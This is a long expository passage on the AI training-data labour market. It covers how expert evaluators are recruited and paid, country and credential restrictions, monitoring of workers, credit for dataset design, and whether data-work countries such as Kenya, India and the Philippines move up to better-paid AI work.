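AI companies also need experts to measure their models. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain this with a formula for how well a test question separates strong models from weaker ones:

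d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how well developers or models already know the question or its type. The function φ is largest when difficulty equals ability. If both are 5 on a scale of 10, the question is at its most useful, though it loses half its value if z is 0.5. Once the best models reach 8, nearly all of them answer correctly, so the question hardly helps to rank them and someone has to write a harder one.

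Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of questions rises faster and faster with their difficulty, because few people can write the hardest ones. In their view, ten thousand ordinary evaluators can't replace a hundred outstanding ones, since the ordinary evaluators would mostly write questions that models can already answer. They don't test this directly. They accept that large numbers of workers are still useful for routine labelling, so an AI company may well buy both kinds of data at once.

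### The vendors and their recruits

Three 19-year-olds from the San Francisco Bay Area founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment site that used AI interviews to match engineers overseas with technology companies. So many AI developers asked it for professionals to produce training data that it changed its business. By October 2025 it was valued at $10 billion, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week.

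Its rivals also advertise their workers' credentials. Surge AI mentions senior McKinsey consultants and lawyers who argue before the Supreme Court, while Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 people with degrees. These are marketing claims and don't show who does most of the work. On the British platform Prolific, experts now make up 30 per cent of participants, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

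Handshake, a job site for people early in their careers, began matching its users with AI training work in 2025. In August of that year it reported that job postings had fallen by more than 16 per cent in a year, while applications per posting had risen by 26 per cent. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a similar supply of recruits, including laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and people with new advanced degrees. American vendors have less reason to recruit experts in Nairobi or Manila when so many qualified people close to their clients are looking for work.

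Expertise in this market need not be academic. Vendors have advertised for chefs, private detectives, police sergeants and rental-desk clerks. One advert sought an expert in North American teenage humour who could explain jokes clearly and knew the slang. The Kenyans who labelled YouTube comments for Koch and colleagues also had to know local slang, but earned at most $13.92 a day. The two jobs may differ in difficulty, but knowledge of slang seems more likely to count as expertise when a well-funded client wants it.

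### From advert to first task

A woman whom Dzieza calls Katya had lost her job in content marketing, much of which AI had automated. On LinkedIn, she saw Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting work from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, which asked her to turn on her camera and talk to an AI interviewer named Melvin. She thought it was a scam and closed the page, but she was still out of work a few weeks later and accepted when Mercor invited her to apply. Other recruits hear about the work from colleagues. One screenwriter found it through a Facebook group for members of the Writers Guild of America. People in any country may never hear about the work if they lack such contacts, but this probably excludes more people in countries where few professionals already do it.

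An applicant's country can also rule them out. On 5 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) listed 4,968 roles. Of these, 96 per cent were remote, but only 18 per cent, or roughly 890, were open to applicants worldwide. The country rules vary even between jobs at the same vendor.

| Role | Vendor | Advertised hourly pay | Where applicants can live |
|---|---|---|---|
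| Business strategy expert | micro1 | $40–$120 | Canada and the United States |
| Checker of AI-written code | Sovrano AI | Up to $100 | 16 countries, none in Africa or Asia |
| Mineral exploration geophysicist | Mercor | $80–$90 | Most countries |
| English language expert | micro1 | $15–$45 | Nigeria, according to the job title |

The 18 per cent figure doesn't mean that the other 82 per cent of listings are open only to people in rich countries. AITraining.jobs' *Coding Expert, AI Trainer at Sovrano AI, up to $100/hr* is open to people in Argentina, Brazil, Romania and Ukraine, and micro1's Nigerian job is closed to Americans. One listing can recruit one person or several hundred, so the number of listings doesn't show how many jobs there are. The board's country labels may also be unreliable, since it labels *Medical Experts* "most countries" although the job title is "Medical Doctor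 USA".

Applicants in an eligible country also need certain credentials. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an advert for work at $50 to $60 an hour, asks for current or recent master's studies, or for two to three years' experience and a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution". It doesn't define prestige, but if recruiters go by international university rankings, the rule will favour people who studied in rich countries, where most of the top universities are. A master's student in Lagos could still qualify without a prestigious bachelor's degree, but would also need a recent Mac, which costs many more weeks of local pay in Lagos than in Boston.

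Requiring a professional licence divides people more sharply by country, because governments and professional bodies usually issue licences for one country or state. A Kenyan doctor may read a scan as well as an American doctor but have no American licence. Requiring native English would be harder to defend. Many Indians and Nigerians did all their schooling in English but might hesitate to call it their native language, and a native speaker may write badly, so a writing test would be a more direct measure of skill.

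Mercor's generalists submit a CV and talk to an AI interviewer for three minutes about research and reasoning. Katya was asked specific questions that seemed to be based on her CV. Such interviews could help newcomers from poorer countries, whom employers in the study by Agrawal and colleagues seldom hired, by letting them show some ability before they have a work record. But the software might also misinterpret unfamiliar accents or give higher scores to an American style of self-presentation. Vendors would need to compare interview scores with later work, country by country, to find out which effect is larger.

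Next, the generalists take a short paid test. To take up her offer, Katya had to sign a contract, pass a background check and have monitoring software on her computer. Background checks are easier where courts and universities keep searchable records. Payment can also be an obstacle. AfterQuery, for instance, pays through the online payment company Stripe, so workers must be able to receive money that way. AlgorithmWatch described a black market in American and Canadian accounts, which suggests that identity checks don't keep everyone out.

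### Staying on the project

Passing the checks doesn't guarantee lasting work. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days. She received an offer for a second early on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the induction call. When new tasks appeared, everyone dropped what they were doing to claim them before they ran out. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a worker from Dzieza's report who asked how long a batch would last to know "whether I can sleep or not". If managers release tasks in the American evening, people in Nairobi have to claim them in the middle of the night. A job formally open to Kenyans can therefore still suit Americans better.

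A television writer whom Dzieza calls Chris used a monitoring program, Insightful, that timed his work to the second. Mercor could deduct time that the program classed as unproductive. Workers who took too long sometimes disappeared from the project, so Chris turned the timer off while he read instructions and worked unpaid when he went over the time limit. At $50 an hour, someone who works six hours but records four earns about $33 an hour.

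Vendors say they need monitoring to record hours accurately and stop workers from using AI. Their clients are paying for human judgement, and *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found that AI suggestions change that judgement a great deal. The researchers hired 410 crowd workers through Prolific to label the themes in conversations held in New York and Boston. Among workers who did not see GPT-4's suggested labels for the New York conversations, the majority chose only 40 per cent of those labels. Among workers who saw them, the majority accepted 81 to 87 per cent. Specialists might be less influenced by the suggestions.

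Strict time limits can also lead workers to break the ban on AI. A retail specialist at Mercor saw the limit for each task fall from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked two chatbots for questions they couldn't answer.

### What the experts earn

The $400 rate is for civil rights lawyers. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, also reports adverts offering $170 an hour to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. These rates are far above the median on AITraining.jobs, which was $50 an hour in December 2026. The site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives $60 for coding. The site may earn a commission when people sign up through its links, so it has some incentive to make the work look attractive. Pay can fall after someone joins. Katya's third project paid $8 an hour less than her first, though the work was almost the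 same, with the added task of stumping the model.

The most detailed figures come from micro1 itself. Esposito and Zhang used its data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance to compare their hourly pay from micro1 with what they reported earning in their main jobs. On average, micro1 paid 15 to 25 per cent more. The premium was 35 to 50 per cent for workers in the top quarter by task difficulty and scarcity of credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks.

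Workers on the hardest quarter of tasks had a premium about 28 percentage points higher than workers on the easiest quarter, after the researchers controlled for field, credentials and experience. The difference remained large when they also controlled for the time a task took. This is some evidence that micro1 pays for the difficulty of the work as well as for credentials.

The average premium probably overstates how much better this work pays. Professionals are more likely to take extra work if it pays better than their usual job, so the data may leave out those who would have earned less. Many employees also have paid holidays or a pension, which contractors usually lack. micro1 sells expert labour, so it benefits from evidence that this labour is scarce and valuable.

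Esposito and Zhang give no breakdown by country. They write that micro1 bases experts' pay on output, not on the geographic wage norms of ordinary jobs, but a premium over each person's own salary can't show this. Suppose one lawyer earns $100 an hour in New York and another earns $10 in Nairobi. If micro1 pays them $120 and $12 for the same task, both get a 20 per cent premium, but the New York lawyer earns ten times as much.

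If micro1 paid both lawyers $120, the premium in Nairobi would be 1,100 per cent. Even if such people made up only 2 per cent of the sample, they would add 22 percentage points to the average. An average of 15 to 25 per cent therefore suggests that the data include very few people from low-wage countries or that micro1 pays them much less than its American experts. This inference is weaker if the researchers capped extreme values or adjusted for local prices.

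### Reserved for rich countries or open to talent?

The expert data market can be seen as a new upper tier of data work that people with credentials from rich countries keep largely to themselves. Wallerstein's account of merit rules would predict this. Employers can apply a demanding test fairly to everyone who takes it, while residence rules and university prestige determine who can take it. AITraining.jobs' listing *Independent Consultant/Entrepreneur, Sales, Marketing & Business Strategy (Domain Expert) at micro1* fits this description, since a consultant in Nairobi can't apply for it, however well she can judge a sales proposal.

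The more hopeful interpretation is that vendors have made it easier for clients to find able people anywhere. Mercor's first business was based on the idea that American companies had trouble identifying good engineers abroad. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert* offers people in most countries $80 to $90 an hour, which is more than many of them could earn locally. Even the lowest rate in micro1's Nigerian advert, $15, is ten times what Hugo's data worker in Nigeria earned in 2023. Some demanding work has also gone to poorer countries. Most of the people who checked AI agents for NVIDIA's OSWorld-Pro were in India or Nigeria.

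There are good reasons for some local hiring. A lawyer who grades answers about American civil rights law needs to know that law, and an American doctor is more likely to know which drugs and procedures American hospitals use. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that people with ties to the communities in the conversations they label might respond differently to AI suggestions. Tax, sanctions and employment law can also make hiring in some countries risky for a vendor.

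These reasons apply to some tasks much better than to others. Condensed matter physics is the same in Bangalore and Boston, and so is most of the knowledge needed to find a missed case in a computer program. Yet Sovrano AI's coding job is open to people in Ukraine and closed to people in India. The company may have a legal or practical reason, but differences in programming knowledge between the two countries can't explain the restriction. Katya's second project at Mercor involved chatbot conversations with people who seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Teachers from those countries would have been at least as well placed to judge the conversations.

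Demand for American lawyers comes partly from the clients being American. Credentials from other countries could gain value if more clients came from outside the United States. A developer that wanted a model to advise Vietnamese businesses, for example, would need someone who knows Vietnamese law. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win customers there, including Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

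For now, the adverts fit neither interpretation completely. Some well-paid work is open to qualified people in poorer countries, but residence rules exclude many of them from other jobs they could probably do. The adverts don't show how many people each rule affects, because a job open to people in most countries may still go almost entirely to Americans.

### Where applicants drop out

Public documents contain little about which applicants are hired as experts. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined three years of published material on six families of AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. It found limited detail on how the companies select and train annotators or how the annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Vendors could fill this gap with records of how many applicants from each country pass each stage of selection.

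| Applicants remaining | United States | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Met the residence rule | 1,000 | 400 |
| Passed the credential check | 500 | 80 |
| Passed the AI interview | 250 | 40 |
| Passed the test task | 100 | 16 |

In this invented example, Americans are more than six times as likely as Nigerians to succeed, and the whole gap comes from the first two checks. In both groups, half of those who reach the interview pass it, and 40 per cent of those who remain pass the test. A vendor that published only its test results could truthfully report that Nigerians and Americans did equally well.

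These numbers still wouldn't show whether the credential check was unfair, because the people it rejected might have failed later. To find out, the vendor could let a random sample of rejected applicants take the interview and the test. Among applicants who passed the credential check, one in five passes both. If the rejected Nigerians passed at the same rate, the check would be keeping out people as able as those it let in. If only one in fifty passed, it would be saving time for both the vendor and the applicants.

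The same experiment would work for residence rules wherever the vendor can legally hire. The records would also need to include each person's pay offer, hours and later quality scores, since a vendor might admit Nigerians and then pay them less or give them fewer tasks. Mercor already pays some applicants to take a short test, so testing a few hundred more would be fairly cheap.

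## Who designs datasets and who gets the credit

A lawyer who writes a rubric for an AI company helps decide what counts as a good legal answer. Most annotators have no such say. They receive a list of categories and match each picture or sentence to one of them.

When a canteen uses a camera at the till to recognise the food on each tray, somebody has to decide whether free bread counts as an item and what to do about a phone next to the plate. These decisions affect what the software recognises and what the diner pays. An annotator who outlines the bread and chooses its label only applies these decisions.

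People who design a dataset can publish a paper about it and build a career on it, while the people who apply its categories to the data usually remain anonymous. Whether this is fair depends partly on how far designing the categories can be separated from applying them.

### A canteen till and a shop camera

In *The problem with annotation* (2023), Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli traced two French AI systems, one of them a canteen till, back to annotators in Madagascar, beginning with the start-ups that sold the systems. They interviewed 26 data workers and eight start-up employees. One start-up introduced the researchers to its supplier, and a start-up also provided money to pay interviewees, so the study probably describes better working relationships than most.

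The first start-up, which the researchers call Automatik, built the till for a catering company. Staff in Paris found out what the caterer wanted and wrote a labelling guide. Team leaders in Madagascar discussed the guide and trained the annotators, who outlined and labelled each dish. If a tray didn't fit the rules, an annotator asked a team leader, who could pass the question to Paris through the messaging service Slack. The Paris staff then revised the guide and sometimes asked for the work to be redone.

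Automatik's chief executive admitted that the first guide always left something out, and said annotators told the company how to improve its tools. He also called annotation "a low-value task". It made up between 1 and 5 per cent of a project's cost.

The second start-up, AIView, sold shops anti-theft cameras that relied on people in Madagascar to spot the thieves. Its technicians studied recordings from each store and designed two labels, "theft" and "suspicious". Annotators watched clips of six to eight seconds and had less than a minute to label each one. They noticed shoppers hiding goods in their clothes, which no label covered. They told their team leader, who told AIView, and AIView added labels.

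| | Canteen till | Shop camera |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem | The caterer and Automatik | The shops and AIView |
| Who wrote the first labels | Automatik's staff in Paris | AIView's staff, with shop employees |
| What annotators contributed | Unclear cases and ideas for better tools | New kinds of theft |
| Another change to the rules | Automatik asked for phones to be marked so that it could blur them | A shop manager wanted no more alerts about shopping bags |
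| Who could approve a change | Automatik | AIView |

Le Ludec and colleagues conclude that the boundary between data work and model-building is porous. This is truer of ideas than of authority. Annotators found problems that the designers had missed, and they could report a missing label, but only the French company could add it. The annotators knew that they had specialised knowledge of food or theft, but still saw their work as "menial" compared with that of data scientists.

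In the same team's wider survey of Malagasy companies, annotators mostly earned €96 to €126 a month, and their supervisors, who passed on the rules, earned eight to ten times as much, according to The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions*. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that French clients gave some of the intermediate management posts to more experienced contractors in North Africa.

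### Why workers accept a label they doubt

Asking questions was harder for the workers in Miceli and Posada's study, *The Data-Production Dispositif*, than for Automatik's annotators. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a network of words, practices and objects through which power works. Between 2019 and 2021, Miceli and Posada studied three platforms in Venezuela and an office-based vendor in Buenos Aires, which they call Alamo. They read 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight people from companies that order data. They found the Venezuelans through online workers' groups and entered Alamo with its management's permission.

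The instructions often contained threats. One document said that people who gave "low quality responses" would be "banned and not paid". An answer usually counted as low quality if it differed from the client's. An engineer at a German company that orders data told the researchers, "Noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." One platform put recruits through unpaid, week-long "boot camps". A worker recalled that the trainers there told them to think like a machine.

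The software also made it hard for workers to disagree with the labels. Most screens offered a fixed menu of them. Many platform tasks had only two real choices, plus an "other" for when neither applied. In one task on gender, the choices were "male", "female" and "other", and "other" meant that there was no face in the box. A worker who saw a face but couldn't tell the person's gender had no correct answer to give and no way to tell the client.

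Workers also had a financial reason to keep quiet. The Venezuelan platforms paid workers only once they had earned a minimum of between $5 and $12, and workers who were banned before then lost the money. Workers earned about $20 a week on average, while the country's minimum wage was, by their account, around $1 a month. One of them, Olivia, had diabetes and paid for her insulin from her earnings, so she had little reason to risk her account by objecting to a category she disliked.

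Alamo's workers had secure jobs with regular salaries, at Argentina's minimum wage of about $1.70 an hour, and team leaders who answered their questions. This security made it safer to ask. One client asked them to invent the labels for vehicles in a road video, but it wanted "neutral" Spanish without Argentine idioms, so workers and managers debated which words the client would consider neutral. The client still had the final say, and most workers said they would follow its view if they were unsure about an instruction, because the client knew what the system was for.

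*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), based on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies, similarly found that people mostly took such categories for granted. It argues that companies present a choice about meaning as a technical matter. *Discipline and Label* describes a common assumption that whoever pays for a project may decide what its labels mean. This research establishes that many workers had good reasons not to object, but interviews are less useful for estimating how many labels those workers would have changed.

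### A post that a Latin American might label differently

Gonzalo, one of the Venezuelans in Miceli and Posada's study, had to identify hateful posts on social media. The instructions gave simple examples, but the actual posts were harder to judge. He said the client would not consider a sentence like "kick the latinos out" hateful, although a Latino would. If he followed his own judgement, the client would mark his answer wrong.

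A filter trained on the client's label could learn to leave such posts online. Gonzalo's background is relevant here, as it wouldn't be if he were outlining a lorry, because he belongs to the group that the sentence attacks. His account is one worker's recollection, and the client may have wanted a narrow definition. Many of the hate-speech tasks in the study relied on categories protected by American law. Even so, the client would need to hear the objection to take it into account.

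Local knowledge is not always a reason to change the labels. In another task, workers had to sort faces into "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous", categories that made little sense to many of the Latin American workers. American categories might have been right if the system was for American users, but then it was odd to hire Venezuelans who didn't share the client's idea of race. The client presumably chose them because their labour was cheap.

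### Model work and data work

Data work has low status even among people who build AI. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) calls data the "most under-valued and de-glamorised aspect of AI". It is based on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States and several East and West African countries, who worked in areas where mistakes can do serious harm, such as health.

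It links this low status to "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes others that grow and appear much later. For example, if annotators misunderstand a rule about tumours, nobody may notice until doctors start using the model. The study found that such cascades had a prevalence of 92 per cent but were often avoidable. By this argument, neglecting data work harms AI companies as well as the workers.

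The interviewees were practitioners, not outsourced annotators, so the study provides little direct evidence of how companies treat annotators in Nairobi or Caracas. But if a well-paid engineer gains little prestige from improving a dataset, an annotator hired through several layers of subcontractors is likely to gain less.

Research on data workers also describes a lack of recognition for their work. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* aims to counter what it calls the "systematic erasure" of their labour and professional identities. *Learners in the loop* describes a "systematic misrecognition" of workers' abilities and contributions to technology.

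### Whose datasets other researchers use

Credit for designing datasets is unevenly spread. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues examined which datasets machine-learning researchers used, and found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the recorded uses. Popular datasets tend to become more popular, because researchers who want to compare a new model with older ones need to test it on the same data.

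*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined nearly 4,000 public datasets of text, speech and video. It found that many more languages and countries had appeared in such datasets since 2013, but that the balance between them had barely improved. African research groups now design datasets too, but a few institutions already supplied the usual tests when these groups entered the field.

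These audits trace the organisations and sources behind datasets, which can be far from the people who labelled the data. Tens of thousands of Mechanical Turk workers in many countries helped label ImageNet, but researchers who use it cite the small team that designed it. The audits can't cover the private datasets that AI companies order from vendors, so they may miss much of the data work in poorer countries.

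### What papers report about annotators

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with language, disclose about the people who label their data. It covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details from the papers. On a test set of 41 papers, it matched the agreed answers roughly 80 per cent of the time, about as often as two people matched each other.

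In the audit, papers reported annotators' expertise for 86.5 per cent of tasks and their training for 18.7 per cent. The expertise figure is high partly because it includes the roughly 40 per cent of tasks that the audit classed as needing no special knowledge. Papers described annotators as having some relevant expertise for only about 47 per cent of tasks. Expertise was also hard to classify, and two people checking the same task chose the same category only about half the time.

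Papers have become much more open about pay, but not about where annotators live.

| Share of tasks for which papers reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether annotators were paid or unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% |
| A specific rate of pay | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Annotators' training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Annotators' country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Annotators' country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |

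Over the whole period, papers gave a specific pay rate for 28 per cent of tasks and the annotators' country of residence for 14 per cent. With so little information, readers usually can't tell whether a dataset relied on cheap labour abroad, or whether the annotators knew the society they were judging. The true reporting rates may be lower, since the researchers searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation or evaluation. An omission doesn't prove bad treatment, though, since a team may have trained its annotators well and not mentioned it.

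The audit also found that the share of tasks done by crowdworkers fell from 47 to 25 per cent, while the share done by people with specialised knowledge rose from 19 to 37 per cent. This resembles the growth of expert hiring in industry, although academic papers are a poor guide to what AI companies buy.

### The case for central instructions

Clients have a good reason to want all annotators to follow the same rules. Cecilia, a worker in Miceli and Posada's study, recalled her platform explaining that if an annotator labels a police car as an ordinary car, a self-driving car may learn to treat it as one. A manager at a Bulgarian vendor said that mistakes came less from laziness than from people interpreting the same picture differently. If half the annotators call an electric scooter a bicycle and the other half call it a motorcycle, the model is trained on contradictory labels, even if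 both answers are reasonable.

The client also knows things the annotators don't, such as what the product must do and which laws apply to it. A worker who sees one photograph at a time may suggest a category that causes problems elsewhere. If the client is responsible for the finished system, it needs the final say over the labels.

Scientific authorship normally goes to people who shape a study or interpret its results. An interviewer who reads out a survey isn't usually an author, however carefully they do it, and an annotator who applies a finished guide has much the same role. Pay and acknowledgement may reward this work better than a place on a list of 30,000 authors.

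This argument is convincing for annotation that only applies existing rules. It also implies that people who change the rules should get some credit for design. AIView's annotators discovered a kind of theft that its labels didn't cover, and Venezuelan workers write Spanish guides that translate clients' categories and explain when to apply them. These count as small contributions to design under the standard of authorship that favours designers.

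A group can also write the rules together and still produce uniform labels. For their audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues used 12 annotators, from master's students to professors, some of whom also co-wrote the paper. The group tried out the categories, discussed their disagreements and revised the scheme, then chose answers from fixed lists. The staff time cost about €6,300 for 41 usable papers, or roughly €154 each. Running Gemini on the much larger collection cost €8,300, or about €5 for each paper in the final set.

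### Sharing the design

Other researchers have invited people with direct knowledge of a subject to help design the labels for datasets about it. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, held workshops where journalists and activists annotated news stories about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The first workshop used English, Spanish and Portuguese. Participants discussed the stories and later annotated more in their own time. They also discussed whether AI should have any role in this kind of reporting, a decision that annotators can almost never influence.

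Participation gave more people a say in the categories, but the group still had to settle on standard labels. The researchers found that they needed to limit how much context people considered and work towards what they call a "tactical consensus", in which participants could accept a shared label for a particular purpose without giving up their different views of a story.

The workshops produced an annotated dataset in several languages and a detailed account of how to run such a process. Much of the evidence comes from recordings, feedback surveys and brainstorming boards, which are good sources on how people worked together but can't establish whether a model trained on the labels would perform better. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier project that gives a clearer example of better labels. Patton and colleagues worked with community members to interpret gang-related Twitter posts,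 and picked up meanings in the words, pictures and emojis that researchers might otherwise have missed.

This way of working takes time and trust. Five of the six researchers had already spent five years together on a project about feminicide, which had given them a network of activists and journalists. Reading about violence was distressing, so the researchers had to offer less emotionally demanding ways to take part. Payment was also awkward, because they wanted to reward participants' work without turning the relationship into a simple purchase of labour.

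Outsourced annotators would probably have a different worry about payment. The participants in these workshops already cared about the subject, whereas someone on piece rates loses income during every hour of discussion. A client could solve this by paying annotators for the time. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, a four-hour discussion with 20 annotators would cost $1,000. A large client might object more to the delay and the loss of control than to the cost.

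## Do data-work countries move up to better-paid AI work?

A vendor that designed its own datasets could charge for more than its workers' hours. If many vendors in a country did this, the country would have a better position in the AI industry. Economists call such moves upgrading. In one case, annotators in Madagascar found gaps in a French start-up's labels, but only the start-up could fill them, and it sold the finished product.

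### Four kinds of upgrading

*Learning and Earning in Global Garment and Footwear Chains* (Schmitz, 2006) distinguishes four kinds of upgrading. Schmitz was writing about factories, but each kind has an equivalent in data work.

| Kind | What changes | What a data-work vendor might do |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The firm makes the same thing more efficiently | Use software to draw the first outlines, so that each annotator finishes more images |
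| Product | The firm makes something more sophisticated | Move from tagging photographs to checking the work of AI agents |
| Functional | The firm takes on new functions, such as design or marketing | Write the labelling scheme, or sell datasets under its own name |
| Inter-sectoral | The firm uses what it has learned in another industry | Use its experience of labelling scans to sell software to hospitals |

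A vendor can upgrade without its workers gaining anything. If new software doubles an annotator's output and the client halves the price per image, the vendor earns the same from each hour of labour and has no more money for wages. Functional upgrading, such as moving from labelling datasets to designing and owning them, would do most to change a country's position, because a dataset's owner can build products on it for years, while the vendor that labelled it earns a single fee.

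### What clients teach and what they keep

Optimists predict that working for demanding foreign clients will serve as a kind of training. In *Governance in Global Value Chains*, Humphrey and Schmitz (2001) describe how lead firms press suppliers to cut costs, raise quality and deliver faster, but also advise them on organising the work and training staff. They use this to explain how Brazil's shoe industry in the early 1970s and Vietnam's garment industry in the late 1990s became major exporters so quickly. A client that audits a vendor's labels and explains the mistakes could have a similar effect.

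The pessimistic prediction is that clients keep design and marketing for themselves. Humphrey and Schmitz accept that close supervision, which speeds up learning in production, can also make it harder for suppliers to take on these functions. According to Schmitz, researchers agreed by 2006 that suppliers under close control quickly improved their processes and products, but they still disagreed about functional upgrading, the move into work such as design and marketing.

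Brazil's leading shoe exporters put off serious investment in design and marketing for almost two decades because they feared upsetting an American buyer that took 80 per cent of their output. They changed course only when profits from contract work fell rapidly. Clothing makers in Mauritius tried to launch brands in Europe, but most gave up because they had underestimated the money and expertise needed. Taiwanese computer companies did better. Some began designing their own products while still earning money from making goods to other companies' designs.

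Clients also have less reason to teach a supplier once it is reliable. In the early 1990s, the largest American buyer of Brazilian shoes moved much of its technical department from Brazil to China, where suppliers were newer and more likely to fail.

Lead firms in AI probably have as much reason to protect dataset design as shoe companies have to protect their brands, since a labelling scheme can reveal what a company plans to build. Small vendors also struggle to win contracts. Tech Policy Press' *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy* argues that the industry's reliance on intermediaries favours large subcontractors over small local firms, because clients trust the large firms' reputations.

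### A randomised trial in Nairobi

The best causal evidence is about workers rather than vendors. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) tested whether access to a job at Sama left people better off than similar people without that access. Sama was a partner in the study.

The participants had applied for Sama's free training course, which taught digital skills for five hours a day over ten days. Applicants had to be between 18 and 35, speak good English and have finished secondary school. The programme recruited mainly in low-income settlements, and most applicants had little or no experience of formal work.

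The researchers randomly divided 1,115 eligible applicants into three groups. One group got neither training nor a referral to Sama, where successful applicants tagged images and did other data work. Another took the training course but could not apply to Sama afterwards. The third got both the training and a referral. This group was the largest because Sama had won a big contract and needed staff, so for three months it wanted everyone on the course to be eligible for its jobs.

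The researchers surveyed people by phone after about 16 months and again after about two and a half years. In the table, the figure for each of the two trained groups is the control group's average in the final survey plus the estimated effect.

| | Control | Training only | Training and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 281 | 286 | 548 |
| Monthly earnings (Kenyan shillings) | 13,440 | 15,473 | 18,413 |
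| Unemployed | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | 28.0 | 33.4 |

Training with a referral raised earnings by 37 per cent and cut unemployment by 10 percentage points. Earnings rose by 60 per cent for women and 26 per cent for men. Only about half of the referral group worked at Sama, because applicants still had to pass interviews. If the referral helped only the people Sama hired, their average gain was about 10,000 shillings a month, nearly three quarters of what the control group earned.

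Much of this gain came from having a job or working longer hours. Earnings rose by 37 per cent and hours by 22 per cent, so average pay per hour was only about 12 per cent higher.

Training alone had no clear benefit. After 16 months, people who got only the course earned no more than the control group, and significantly less on one measure. By the final survey, their average earnings were 15 per cent higher than the control group's, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Only men's earnings had recovered. Atkin and his co-authors think the course raised people's hopes of a technology job without giving them a way to get one, so some turned down other work while they waited. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomised trials, also concludes that training without a referral did not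 raise employment or earnings.

The final results are more reliable than the earlier ones. After 16 months, only about 60 per cent of the referral group answered the survey, compared with about 90 per cent of the control group, partly because people with jobs were harder to reach. By the end, about 85 per cent of each group responded.

Sama's entry-level workers received an average of $301 a month, including benefits, about two and a half times Kenya's formal minimum wage. Over 22 nine-hour shifts a month, that comes to $1.52 an hour, close to the pay that critics condemned when Sama's staff labelled text for OpenAI. The trial supports the economists' view that such a job can be much better than the alternatives. But it took place before the OpenAI contract, so it cannot show whether the pay made up for reading descriptions of abuse.

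Other trials suggest that results depend on the job. Blattman, Dercon and Franklin (2018) found that a one-time offer of a factory job in Ethiopia did little except make industrial work somewhat more likely, while a $300 grant with business training raised earnings by a third after a year. Sama's relatively high wage may explain why its referrals worked better.

In the final survey, people who had left Sama earned about 8,300 shillings a month more than people in the referral group whom Sama had never hired, and almost as much as current employees. Atkin and colleagues suggest that other employers valued the experience. This is plausible, because *Employment Exposure* (Godlonton, 2018) found large returns to work experience in a randomised study of short-term jobs for young men in urban Malawi. But Sama chose whom to hire and employees chose when to leave, so those who left may have been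 more capable from the start.

The trial did not test whether annotators were promoted or whether Sama took on more valuable work. It also doesn't show how many jobs Sama added to the Kenyan economy. If Sama had a fixed number of vacancies, a referral for one applicant could have kept another from being hired.

### India and the Philippines

India and the Philippines sold other services abroad long before the recent demand for AI data, so there is a longer record to judge. India's industry specialises in software and IT services and employs more than 5 million people. The Philippines leads the world in call centres and back-office work, with more than 1.6 million employees. These figures come from *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study of how AI is changing digital services.

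India moved further up. Its companies began by sending programmers to work in clients' offices abroad, then ran whole projects from India and later opened offices in other countries, including the Philippines. Two of them, Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, are now among the world's leading outsourcing providers. In Bjurman Bergman and Wang's list of commonly outsourced tasks, Kenya and the Philippines are the main providers for the category that includes annotation, while AI modelling is listed under India. Low-paid work also remains in India, where firms such as Tika Data hire annotators in small towns.

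The Philippines has mostly upgraded its products. Companies there have added animation and specialised health services, such as translating patients' charts into billing codes. Foreign companies own most of the industry and have better technology. Among service firms with fast broadband, foreign-owned ones use three times as much data and software per worker as domestic ones. Bjurman Bergman and Wang class the country as a "mature lower-skilled exporter". *The Philippines AI Imperative* (2026), a commentary on the country's prospects, attributes the country's difficulty in moving up to gaps in skills, innovation and the ownership of intellectual property. Outsourcing has still given Filipinos many jobs, and women hold about 54 per cent of them.

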